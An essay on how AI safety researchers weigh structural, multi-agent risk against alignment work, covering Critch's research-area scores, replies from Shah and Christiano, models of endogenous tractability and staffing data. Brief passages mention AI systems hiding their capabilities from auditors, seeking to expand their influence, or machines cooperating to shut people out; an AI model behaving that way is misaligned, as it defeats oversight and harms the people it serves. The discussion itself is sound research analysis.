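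Legislators and professional bodies usually impose a requirement only if it looks achievable. A large company can plausibly call a demand impossible if the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, but less easily if they are one year away or already exist. A company that meets the demand also shows that its competitors could. Researchers can therefore make a law more likely by guessing what the public will want in 10 to 30 years and publishing honest partial solutions now. Critch warned against exaggerating those solutions, even to help a good law pass.

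If technical work does help to bring about regulation, that contradicts the claim that technical skill can do little about structural risk, because a regulation changes the incentives of every developer at once.

Critch then scored ten existing areas out of 10 for helpfulness and neglect, calling the scores "entirely subjective". Helpfulness is his guess at how much contributions to an area would reduce existential risk, after accounting for any harm from how others use them. Neglect is his judgment of how far technical progress falls short of what is needed.

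| Research area | What it tries to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to combine individual preferences into group decisions | 7 | 5 |
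| Fairness | Make AI decisions fair by some stated definition | 6 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimization | Keep an AI system from doing unintended damage during a task | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Define mathematically what an agent is and how it decides | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI systems together by trial and error | 2 | 4 |
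| Preference learning | Learn what people want in a form that can guide an AI system | 1 | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep AI systems reliable in conditions unlike their training | 1 | 3 |

Some research on single systems scores higher than research on many. Interpretability, which Critch classed as single/single, ties for first place, partly because institutions that can see into each other's AI systems may find it easier to cooperate. Multi-agent learning scores only 2, because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, and because machines that cooperate well with each other might shut people out. Critch thought alignment research in its form at the time did little for existential safety beyond educating researchers, because it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties.

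Critch's scores have no column for tractability. His helpfulness score combines the size of the problem, the usefulness of the research and the possible harm, so readers can't put his scores into the rule and compare the result with Shah's. The scores show what Critch would work on, but they aren't evidence that accountability research will succeed. He described the technical work in that area as highly undeveloped.

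Critch's reason for thinking beyond individual systems is partly arithmetic. He imagines a million operations, such as deployments of AI systems, any one of which could end in catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that all of them are safe, we would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each, on average, because 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55. Ordinary product testing doesn't come close to providing that confidence. But the calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and a shared safeguard or defect would change the result.

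Several readers disputed the idea that missing technology holds regulation back. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document their development and testing, including for diagnostic devices that use AI. Regulators audit these records and can keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that lawmakers could impose the same rules on other powerful AI systems without waiting for progress in interpretability, fairness or accountability. This is a good objection, but it covers only some regulatory demands. Critch and Krueger had warned that a system may behave in ways that hide what it can do, and an auditor could read complete records without discovering that.

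Daniel Filan worried that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. Established companies sometimes capture their regulators and get rules that mainly hurt new competitors. Critch still valued Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, because it had started governments deciding what companies may design their systems to do. Another reader asked for worked-out examples of future demands that would have to wait for research, which is what the argument most needed.

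Shah accepted much of Critch's mechanism but drew a different conclusion. Most demands are phrased vaguely in ordinary language. To meet one, a developer must decide which behavior satisfies it, train the system to behave that way, and make sure the behavior persists in new situations. The training step draws on methods close to preference learning and the last step on robustness, the two areas that Critch had scored lowest. Shah's example was keeping language systems from deceiving people into thinking they are human. On this point, both assumed that some technical work would serve governance but disagreed about which work.

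### Christiano's reply

Christiano asked what work would remain if researchers solved single/single alignment. Firms and governments could use the same techniques as individuals, and AI systems that represent people could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that serious problems would remain, but asked which ones technical research could address.

He saw two main responses. One is to improve the relevant institutions directly, in anticipation of the changes AI will bring. He considered this one of the most important ways to make the world better, though most of this work would not look like AI research. The other is to make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society in a good direction. He ranked this among the most important kinds of research on AI's impact other than alignment. Earlier in the discussion he had mentioned AI that helps people negotiate and draft agreements.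 He thought neither response had much in common with computational social choice, and added that he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to work on them.

For institutions, this is the argument from comparative advantage, and it is plausible, since few programmers know how to reform a legislature. But Christiano's parenthesis also covers the second response, making AI systems better at particular tasks, and he offered no argument for it. It is hard to accept there, because that work is ordinarily done by machine learning researchers, though they would need help from people who understand negotiation or law. His own list of priorities therefore includes a large technical contribution to reducing structural risk.

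Sammy Martin, who was studying how learning algorithms behave in repeated votes, objected that Christiano was judging too early. Martin argued that experiments might show that AI systems tend to coordinate in a harmful way that a specific new regulation could prevent, and that until someone runs them, nobody can know whether AI needs anything beyond good government in general. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out. He said he wasn't recommending that everyone rely on alignment, and was trying to understand why Critch valued social choice research so much more highly.

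Christiano also disputed the claim that research on reliability mostly brings dangerous systems to market sooner. He thought Critch might be assuming that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. To use invented numbers, if that level is 5 and reliability grows by 1 a year, companies release the product after five years. If research raises the growth to 1.5 a year, they release it after three years and four months, and it is no safer. Christiano suggested that companies instead look at several qualities together. If they release a product when its reliability and speed add up to 10, and both grow by 1 a year, they still release it after five years, with reliability at 5. If research raises reliability's growth to 1.5 a year, they release it after four years, with reliability at 6. Society has less time to prepare under either assumption, but under Christiano's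 it gets a safer product. Critch replied in 2021 that he did think of reliability as the dominant factor, close enough to the only one. Neither gave data on how companies decide.

### Disputes about size and disputes about tractability

Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks were, and said an argument about their relative size was the main thing that would change Christiano's mind. Shah explained the disagreement similarly. His 10% was low partly because he expected incentives to solve most of the alignment problem, and Critch might have agreed with him about that. If so, Shah thought, they differed mainly on whether existing governance could handle the rest, and he was much more optimistic that it could.

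Shah defended that optimism to Krueger by arguing that American institutions supply water and electricity, teach children to read, and have avoided nuclear war. Krueger answered that the same institutions are failing on climate change. Shah accepted this as a point against his position, though he probably gave it less weight than Krueger did. He also said that nearly all his reasons for optimism assumed no huge sudden jump in technology. ARCHES contains a thought experiment about such a jump, in which half of all people learn to think a thousand times faster. Critch and Krueger suggest that diplomacy and science might flourish, but that pollution or attempts to seize power might become uncontrollable first.

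The disagreement about size is partly about classification. Christiano's earlier post *What failure looks like* describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at pursuing whatever it can measure. It also warns of systems that try to expand their own influence, as competitors in an economy do. Both stories resemble structural risk, but Christiano presented them as the most important problems if researchers fail to solve alignment. He would count much of this harm under alignment, while Critch could count similar outcomes as failures among many actors.

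Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced that society-wide alignment should be the main focus, and asked for more detailed arguments. Kosoy listed the questions that would settle the choice of priorities: how quickly each kind of alignment will progress if nobody makes a special effort, how hard each is, whether progress on one depends on the other, and how bad it would be if a small group controlled well-aligned AI. Only the questions about difficulty and dependence concern tractability, while the other two concern how much danger would remain if technical researchers did nothing more.

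On tractability, Shah thought Critch was too hopeful about technical solutions to multi/multi problems, and Christiano doubted that computer scientists should lead the work. Their evidence was thin, since Shah relied on a general impression of history and Christiano on a judgment about skills. Neither cited a serious technical attempt on structural risk that had failed, which would have supported the defense most directly. Critch's evidence was no better. He had a plausible mechanism and his own scores, but few cases in which research had made a law possible.

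### What they said in 2021

In replies under his post, Critch was more explicit about the size of the risk. He put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, and he adopted the term "structural risk" for them. Giving everyone a more powerful and obedient assistant, he argued, would not automatically make society healthier and might only hasten a bad outcome. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent, and visibly fair and beneficial to people other than their owners. Engineers would have to design these properties into the systems, so for Critch structural risk depended partly on how a machine works inside.

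Shah moved closer to Critch's view of how important structural risks are. In a November 2021 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, he said that on most days he thought structural risks were more likely than accidents to cause extinction, though he didn't feel he understood them well. He also doubted that companies would look hard enough for hidden failures without teams dedicated to finding them. He still worked on alignment because it suited him much better and because it seemed to have only one or two core problems, while he thought each structural risk would need its own solution. He said that five stories of structural catastrophe would have little in common except that humans and AI systems interacted in them.

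Google DeepMind later used this argument to justify leaving structural risk out of its strategy. If structural risk is the larger danger and Shah's figures for neglect still hold, the argument required alignment to have an even greater advantage in tractability or fit in 2021 than it did in 2020.

Having many separate problems doesn't create that advantage by itself. Under the rule used above, suppose alignment has an importance of 100 and 100 people working on it, and structural risk consists of ten problems, each with an importance of 10 and 10 people working on it. One more worker adds 100 × T / 100 in alignment and 10 × T / 10 on any of the structural problems, which is the same amount. Solving a structural problem removes less of the total risk, but fewer people are working on it. The number of problems matters if each one requires a lot of preparation before any progress is possible,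 such as years of learning about nuclear deterrence for one and labor markets for another. Shah may well be right that structural work requires such preparation, but the amount would have to be large to outweigh the neglect he described. He also thought technical researchers had something to offer, since in the same interview he called ARCHES "a technical paper about structural risks".

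## Why a problem's tractability depends on who has worked on it

When Shah said that structural problems would each need long preparation, very few technical people had worked on them. The two facts may be connected, because preparation takes longest where nobody has written a textbook, defined a test problem or trained any students. If tractability depends in this way on who has already worked on a problem, it is endogenous, meaning that it is partly a result of earlier choices. A field that explains those choices by citing low tractability is then reasoning partly in a circle.

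### What "tractable" can mean

"Tractable" sometimes describes how hard a problem is for anyone. Cotton-Barratt models this difficulty as a threshold of D units of work. People solve the problem completely when they reach the threshold, and not at all before. Suppose a treaty on military AI needs a device for counting the chips in another country's data centers, and that building one takes 500 person-years of competent engineering. Past hiring can't change that total, though past work reduces how much remains.

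"Tractable" can also describe how hard a problem is for a given person. A hardware engineer could start on the chip counter tomorrow, while a specialist in training language models might need two years of study first. Or it can describe how hard the problem looks to the people now judging it, who may never have worked on it.

People who defend the neglect of structural risk often move between these meanings. A machine learning researcher who finds markets and politics baffling has good evidence that the problem is hard for them, which may be enough to justify their own choice of career. A whole technical field's choice is justified only if the problem would be hard for anyone the field could have trained.

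### How early work makes later work easier

The first people to work on a vague problem have to state part of it clearly enough for others to take up, as MIRI tried to do with mathematics. Once that part is clear, someone can build a benchmark, a shared test that shows whether a new method beats the last one. Researchers can then compare results. Supervisors can give students projects they are likely to finish in three years, and some of those students become teachers themselves.

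Kuhn (1962) described the end of this process in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A mature field has a stock of standard solved examples in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. Newcomers learn by practicing on these examples, and often can't state the rules they have picked up. Reading a good summary is therefore a poor substitute for joining the field, and someone who enters a field with few solved examples has little to practice on.

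Alignment went through the early part of this process fairly recently. A reader of Kwa's 2022 essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* guessed that alignment researchers had by then worked at least 100,000 hours, the equivalent of 20 people working 20 hours a week for five years, without agreeing on a solution. The reader added that they had needed to build a new field because existing tools weren't enough. If those researchers had judged alignment in advance by how easily a machine learning student could start on it, they would have rated its tractability very low.

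Fields also tend to recruit people who resemble their members. A laboratory that needs to run experiments will hire someone who has trained models before. A few years later, that person is reviewing papers and choosing students, and looks for the same skills. The laboratory can end up without any political scientists even if nobody decided against hiring them.

These people then judge which problems are tractable, and they know their own tools best. They can picture the next three experiments on a familiar problem but see only the obstacles in an unfamiliar one. Some funders also explicitly consider who already works in a field. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* describes a scheme that considered the science itself, its possible uses in other sciences, and the scientists, instruments and institutions available to the field. This is sensible for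 a single round of grants, since money achieves little if nobody can spend it well. But a field with few scientists gets a low score, receives little money, and still has few scientists at the next round.

### Problems that don't become puzzles

Kuhn compared ordinary research to solving puzzles. A puzzle has an assured solution, along with rules about what counts as a solution and how to reach it. A problem's importance does not make it a puzzle. Kuhn wrote that pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or "the design of a lasting peace", are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. He compared them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes.

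Kuhn argued that a scientific community mostly admits problems it can assume are solvable with its own concepts and instruments. It dismisses others as metaphysical, as too problematic to be worth the time, or "as the concern of another discipline". The last reason closely resembles the division-of-labor defense, and a community can give it without checking whether anyone in the other discipline is interested. Kuhn also believed this selectivity helps fields progress quickly, because their members concentrate on problems that only a lack of ingenuity should stop them from solving.

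Scientists also interpret failure differently depending on whether a problem is an accepted puzzle. When someone fails at an accepted puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist. Throughout the first half of the eighteenth century, people tried and failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. Most still believed the puzzle could be solved, and one of them solved it in 1750. When someone fails at a problem outside the accepted puzzles, colleagues are more likely to conclude that the problem is hopeless. If technical researchers treat alignment as a puzzle and structural risk as politics, then after ten years of failure on both, they would still think alignment could be solved but would consider structural risk hopeless.

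Kuhn was describing mature sciences. Alignment was not one, so his account fits machine learning better than it fits the small group who founded technical AI safety and took on a problem with no assured solution. His account can explain why machine learning researchers in general were slow to join that group, but not why the founders chose one ill-defined problem over another.

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), a sociology paper, uses its title phrase for research that social movements or other civil society groups think would benefit society broadly, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. Its clearest example of endogenous tractability concerns chlorine. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and a joint US-Canadian advisory commission wanted industry to give up most uses of chlorine, because so many chlorinated chemicals had proved toxic and long-lasting. Frickel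 and colleagues judge that the necessary research on substitutes was technically feasible, but would have lacked money and a sizable group of dedicated scientists after a century in which industry had developed chlorine chemistry instead. One opponent of the phase-out who was close to the commission agreed that the world could live without chlorine, but thought that because we are "captives of our past" it wouldn't happen.

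Benchmarks can also make a related question harder to ask. Residents beside refineries in Louisiana collected air in cheap samplers called buckets, which capture a few minutes of pollution at its worst. The state's standards were averages over eight hours or a year, so officials refused to compare the bucket samples with them. The residents gained some credibility by using the same laboratory analysis as the regulators, and Shell began extensive monitoring in the town of Norco in 2002. But Shell also measured long-term averages, which reveal little about the harm from short peaks. A safety benchmark that scores one model at a time may have a similar effect, because researchers can easily show progress on that model, but a finding about ten companies' models has no score to improve.

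Researchers avoid some topics for reasons unrelated to tractability. In 41 interviews with researchers at prestigious US universities, many described unwritten rules about what they could study. Alcohol researchers, for instance, avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation because they expected a political backlash. Structural risk also involves powerful interests, including those of the companies that employ many safety researchers. Fear of controversy would produce the same neglect as low tractability, and researchers might find it easier to cite low tractability as their reason.

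### When ambition spreads researchers out

Even if everyone misjudges a neglected problem, someone ambitious might still work on it, because a crowded field offers less chance of being first. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, worked out when this happens. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and all agree that the X-rays are more likely to succeed. If they all choose X-rays, nobody builds models, and the community fails if only model building would have worked.

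Suppose a method that n people work on has a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of succeeding, where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as more people join. The formula is Kitcher's, but the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1 for both methods, and p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the chances can be added. If all the chemists use X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of success. The best split, with about 53 on X-rays and 47 on models, raises the chance to 79.5%.

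If the chemists care only about a prize, which each member of the successful group is equally likely to win, they leave the crowded method until nobody can gain by moving. They then split about 63 to 37, which gives the community a 79.2% chance of success. This is almost the best possible chance, although none of them was trying to help the community.

This works because the first people to join a method add the most. Kitcher also considered returns that grow slowly at first and speed up once there is a critical mass. His formula is p(3n² − 2n³/m)/m², where m is the number of people needed to give the method its full chance of success. If m is 30 and all 100 chemists start on X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who leaves alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves. If seven leave together, each has about a 0.6% chance, and others then gain by following them.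 Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once may make a community more flexible.

Kitcher's chemists were choosing between methods for a single problem. He thought personal interests might also help distribute scientists across fields, but warned that the difficulty of retraining could get in the way. A chemist can switch methods far more easily than an engineer can become an expert on treaties. The way science rewards work is another obstacle. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains the practice of rewarding only the first discoverer as a way of allocating resources among research programs for the benefit of society. This requires a discovery that someone can be first to make, and nobody can easily claim credit for an arms race that didn't happen. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) similarly argues that the same reward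 system discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, which is useful work but rarely new.

The hopeful result may also be fragile. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behavior. Kitcher had already acknowledged that the scientists in his model need to know each method's chances of success. He defended this as an idealization of the rough judgments real scientists make, such as that too many people are using a method. Such judgments are harder to make about structural risk and alignment, where even specialists like Shah and Critch disagreed about the basic quantities.

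### The case for treating tractability as fixed

The rule that one more worker adds I × T / R, where I is importance, T is tractability and R is the effort already spent, is true by definition if T can differ at each level of effort. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* makes this point and adds that the rule implies logarithmic returns only if I and T stay constant as effort grows. If tractability is endogenous, T changes with effort, so a case for endogenous tractability has to answer the arguments that T stays constant.

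Cotton-Barratt gives one argument that starts from ignorance. If we have no idea even how many zeros a problem's difficulty has, we can spread our belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years to solve. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5, whether from 10 to 20 person-years or from 10,000 to 20,000. If the first 100 person-years don't solve the problem, the next doubling has a 10% chance of solving it, which is also Kwa's baseline.

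Cotton-Barratt shows that a field with many separate problems has roughly logarithmic returns whether researchers always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost or know nothing and work on every problem at once. In one example of the ignorant case, there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were exactly logarithmic, one more unit of work would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the example, it is worth about a quarter as much. But each problem in these models has a fixed difficulty, so the models leave out how solving one problem can make the next easier by producing textbooks, tools and students.

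Kwa's claim that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability also depends on the assumption that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness. When a reader asked whether the argument was circular, Kwa replied that the conclusion followed from this assumption. The scales that 80,000 Hours uses span eight orders of magnitude for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability, but Kwa thinks tractability spans only two or three in practice. If tractability depends on who has worked on a problem, Kwa's assumption fails at the level of neglect where structural risk may be.

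Both arguments allow for exceptions. Cotton-Barratt notes that returns aren't logarithmic when a task of unknown difficulty also has a predictable part that someone must finish first. If that part takes 1,000 units of work, the first 999 can't solve the problem. Learning how nuclear command or labor markets work could be such a part. Another commenter on Kwa's essay gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines. At the start of the pandemic, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing one, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. The commenter added that early work can still help by attracting later money.

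### A model of two problems

A small model shows when an early lead in tractability outweighs neglect. It is an illustration, and no data about AI safety went into it. Take two equally important problems with identical prospects. People have put 100 person-years into the older one and 5 into the newer one. Let tractability rise with accumulated effort R as

T(R) = M × R² / (R² + H²),

where M is the highest tractability the problem can reach and H is the effort at which it gets halfway there. A large H means a long preparation. The value of one more person-year, I × T / R, becomes

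I × M × R / (R² + H²).

This rises until R equals H, then falls. When R is much larger than H, returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's account. The table sets I × M to 1,000 to make the numbers readable.

| H, in person-years | Value of one more person-year on the older problem | On the newer problem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 | Newer, by 20 times |
| 10 | 9.9 | 40 | Newer, by 4 times |
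| 22.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Equal |
| 50 | 8.0 | 2.0 | Older, by 4 times |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.12 | Older, by 16 times |

The older problem is the better choice when H exceeds the square root of the product of the two efforts, here √(100 × 5), or about 22.4. Below that, the more neglected problem is the better choice despite the older problem's lead.

At H = 50, the older problem is about 81 times as tractable as the newer one, although they differ only in their history. That is within Kwa's hundredfold range, so a gap this large need not mean that the newer problem is unusually hard. Each newcomer who sees the gap is right to join the older problem until it has received 500 person-years of work, which would take 20 years if 20 people worked on it full time. If nobody had ever worked on the newer problem, its first unit of work would be worth nothing, and no newcomer deciding alone would choose it.

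For a funder who can move many people, the better problem to fund depends on how much work they can add. With H still at 50, a block of 20 person-years does more good on the older problem, but a block of 39 or more does more good on the newer one, because later workers benefit from what earlier ones built. So an adviser could be right to steer each individual toward alignment while a foundation would be right to hire a team for structural risk.

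The lead can persist only because the squares in the formula make tractability grow faster than effort at first. Without them, T = M × R / (R + H), and the value of one more person-year is I × M / (R + H), which is always higher for the problem with less past work. So a defender of the theory has to show both that experience makes a problem easier and that there is something like a critical mass, where doubling the effort makes the problem more than twice as tractable.

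The model also does not show that every neglected problem is promising. If the newer problem's M were a tenth of the older one's, the older problem would also be the better choice at H = 10, and newcomers would be right to keep choosing it.

### Objections to the theory

Some problems stay hard however many people work on them. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that about half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. These families belong to one discipline with shared textbooks and methods, so a lack of basic tools probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In drug research, Scannell reports for the OECD that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as knowledge accumulated. This is compatible with the model,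 in which each extra unit of work is worth less once a field is well past H. But it shows that experience helps most at the beginning, and nobody knows how long the beginning lasts for structural risk.

In the chlorine dispute, Frickel and colleagues also identify "undoable science". Regulators tested chlorinated chemicals one at a time, but many thousands of them interacted in ways no laboratory could work through. Calling for more tests only helped preserve a system that couldn't succeed, and critics wanted to regulate the whole class at once. Parts of structural risk may be similar. If the remedy for a race is an agreement to stop racing, expanding the research field could become a way to postpone that agreement.

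Still, we can learn that a problem is intractable only if people have tried to solve it. One of Kwa's commenters reasonably treats effort spent without success as evidence of intractability. Alignment had received at least 100,000 hours of such effort by 2022. Most structural problems had received much less technical effort, so confidence that they are intractable has to rest on something else, such as an argument that no tool could help.

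Progress on political problems may also depend more on timing than on accumulated research. Cotton-Barratt says his models could cover lobbying, but they give a unit of work the same value whenever it is done. A draft treaty can go unread for ten years and become valuable in the week after a crisis, which weakens the comparison with a science that advances steadily. Someone still has to write the draft beforehand, though, and Critch argued that demands for regulation succeed more easily when partial technical solutions already exist.

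The theory also changes some standard advice about timing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) argued that an extra unit of work is worth more when the world needs a solution early, because returns diminish and less work will have been done by then. Where a field needs a critical mass, the opposite can be true. With 5 person-years of past work, an H of 50 and a political opening two years away, a few extra people might achieve very little before it closes, and they would do more good by preparing for a later one.

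The most serious objection is that endogenous tractability can explain anything. A proponent can blame a problem's low tractability on neglect when few people work on it, and can still say it needed more people when many have worked on it without success. To avoid this, the theory has to predict which tractability judgments should change when people move between problems. In the model with H = 50, doubling the work on the newer problem from 5 to 10 person-years makes it almost four times as tractable. If returns were logarithmic and the problem were simply hard, the same doubling would leave its tractability unchanged. In practice, a second group of researchers should get further per person than the first, because it can use the first group's problem statements and tools. If several funded groups in a row each had to start from nothing, that would count against the theory.

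If a problem's tractability depends on who has worked on it, technical researchers who spend a few years on bargaining or arms races should come to see more useful next steps there than equally able colleagues who stayed in alignment. If they report that their skills were useless, then the problem was hard for people like them and didn't just look hard to outsiders. But researchers who already think structural problems are tractable are the most likely to switch, so a fair test would have to ask the same people before and after they moved.

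## Evidence from staffing, funding and career changes

If experience makes a problem more tractable, researchers should also be reluctant to leave the subjects they know, and those who leave should do worse at first. Both predictions are easiest to check in older sciences, where records of grants and papers cover many thousands of careers.

### What it costs to change topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to draw scientists to a different topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects that scientists devise, but it also sets money aside for topics it chooses and invites applications. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in what they fund, and one institute's director said the calls' purposes include opening up relatively neglected fields. A foundation that offered machine learning researchers money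 to study structural risk would be doing much the same thing.

Myers scored each call's similarity to each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare topics the texts share. Myers then used about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls to estimate how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for the competition each scientist could expect. On average, scientists valued a project one standard deviation closer to their past work as much as a fourfold rise in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the figure at an extra $1 million a year.

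One standard deviation is a small move, which Myers illustrates with virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Their possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine for a monkey virus related to HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Similarity also matters most at the top of the scale, where being in the top percentile had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Going from language models to arms races is a far longer move than any of these, so the estimate can't simply be extrapolated to it.

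Part of the cost of changing research topics wouldn't apply to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a researcher who moves from alignment to bargaining between AI systems can keep the same computers and models. Reluctance to move also doesn't show that a researcher would be bad at the new work. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

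Other data do suggest that researchers perform worse when they move to a new research area. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, studied 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They measured each paper's "pivot" by comparing the journals it cites with those its author had cited over the previous three years, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The gap is smaller but still present between papers by the same researcher, so weaker researchers moving more can't fully explain it. It also persisted during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many scientists moved unusually far to work on an obviously important problem.

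*Become a better you* (2021) has a more encouraging result. It compares more than 14,000 scientists with their own past performance, and those who changed direction most were more likely to see their citations rise. Both findings could be true if the first papers in a new area do badly and the people who stay there do well later. That pattern would fit a long period of preparation, but it could also appear because only the successful movers stayed.

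This evidence supports the theory as it applies to individuals, since how tractable a problem is for someone clearly depends on what that person has done before. It is much weaker evidence on whether a problem gets easier for everyone as people join. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), a study of high-energy physicists, even suggests the opposite. Its model explains their moves between topics as an attempt to limit the effort of learning. The best prepared move first, so those who move later need more effort. A new field avoids this only if its early members train students who never have to switch.

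### How many people work on what

The most detailed recent count of people in AI safety, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, covers the field up to September 2025. It estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the new count, the author searched for organizations, partly with Google's Gemini, visited their websites, and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety.

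One reader, an academic, thought the count missed many people whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organizations. The count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but another reader, who worked there, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

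The estimate of fivefold growth in governance is probably too high as well. Another version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts non-technical staff growth at about 30% a year. Working back from 500 at that rate gives about 230 people in 2022, so the earlier figure of 100 must have left many out. The same calculation for technical staff, at 21% a year, gives about 350, which is close to the original 300. Governance has been catching up with technical work, but more slowly than the headline numbers suggest.

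Only about 2% of the list's 620 active technical staff work at organizations it classifies under a structural problem. Two groups with a total of 11 people come under multi-agent alignment, and a two-person group studies lock-in, the danger that a bad distribution of power or values becomes permanent. The labels are crude because each organization gets only one. The list counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers and puts David Krueger's group of 15 under reinforcement learning, although Krueger has argued for years that most of the risk is structural.

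The governance list classifies organizations by activity, such as research or advocacy, and not by the risk they work on, so it doesn't show which ones work on structural risk. That gap matters a great deal for the defense of neglect. The illustrative table below applies the earlier rule for the value of one more worker. It assumes that structural risk is as important as everything else technical researchers work on, and that current staffing is a fair guide to past effort.

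| Governance staff who work on structural risk | Everyone working on structural risk | How many times more tractable the other technical work must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 47 |
| 50 | 63 | 10 |
| 250 | 263 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 513 | 1.2 |

If half of governance staff work on structural risk, a modest advantage in tractability is enough to justify technical researchers' focus on alignment and other technical safety work, but if only a tenth do, the advantage must be tenfold. The strength of the argument therefore depends more on how many governance staff work on structural risk than on facts about machine learning.

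### How specialists rate problems with many agents

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research. The team of eight, three of them from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Participants considered only areas in which they had expertise, and rated their agreement with two statements about each from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

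Every area in the multi-agent category finished in the top 30 when ranked by importance times tractability, and several well-known alignment problems scored lower on tractability. This is not what one would expect if low tractability justified the neglect of problems with many agents.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number who rated tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents built on language models | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
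| Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Safety and unexpected behavior in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
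| Training strong systems by repeatedly amplifying weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

With so few raters, one person changing a 5 to a 3 could reorder much of the table. The raters may also have favored their own fields, which would make any small specialty look promising. But people who knew the alignment problems rated those too and were less optimistic, so loyalty alone doesn't explain the difference. People who have struggled with a problem for ten years may, however, be more sober about it than people who took one up recently.

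The wording of the question partly explains this. Another $10 million is a large increase for a small field and a minor one for a big field, so its effect depends on how much the field has already spent. The specialists were therefore rating something closer to tractability divided by past effort, or T / R, than T alone. A high score for multi-agent research might mean only that the field is neglected. That doesn't help the defense much, since T / R is what a newcomer should care about when two problems are equally important.

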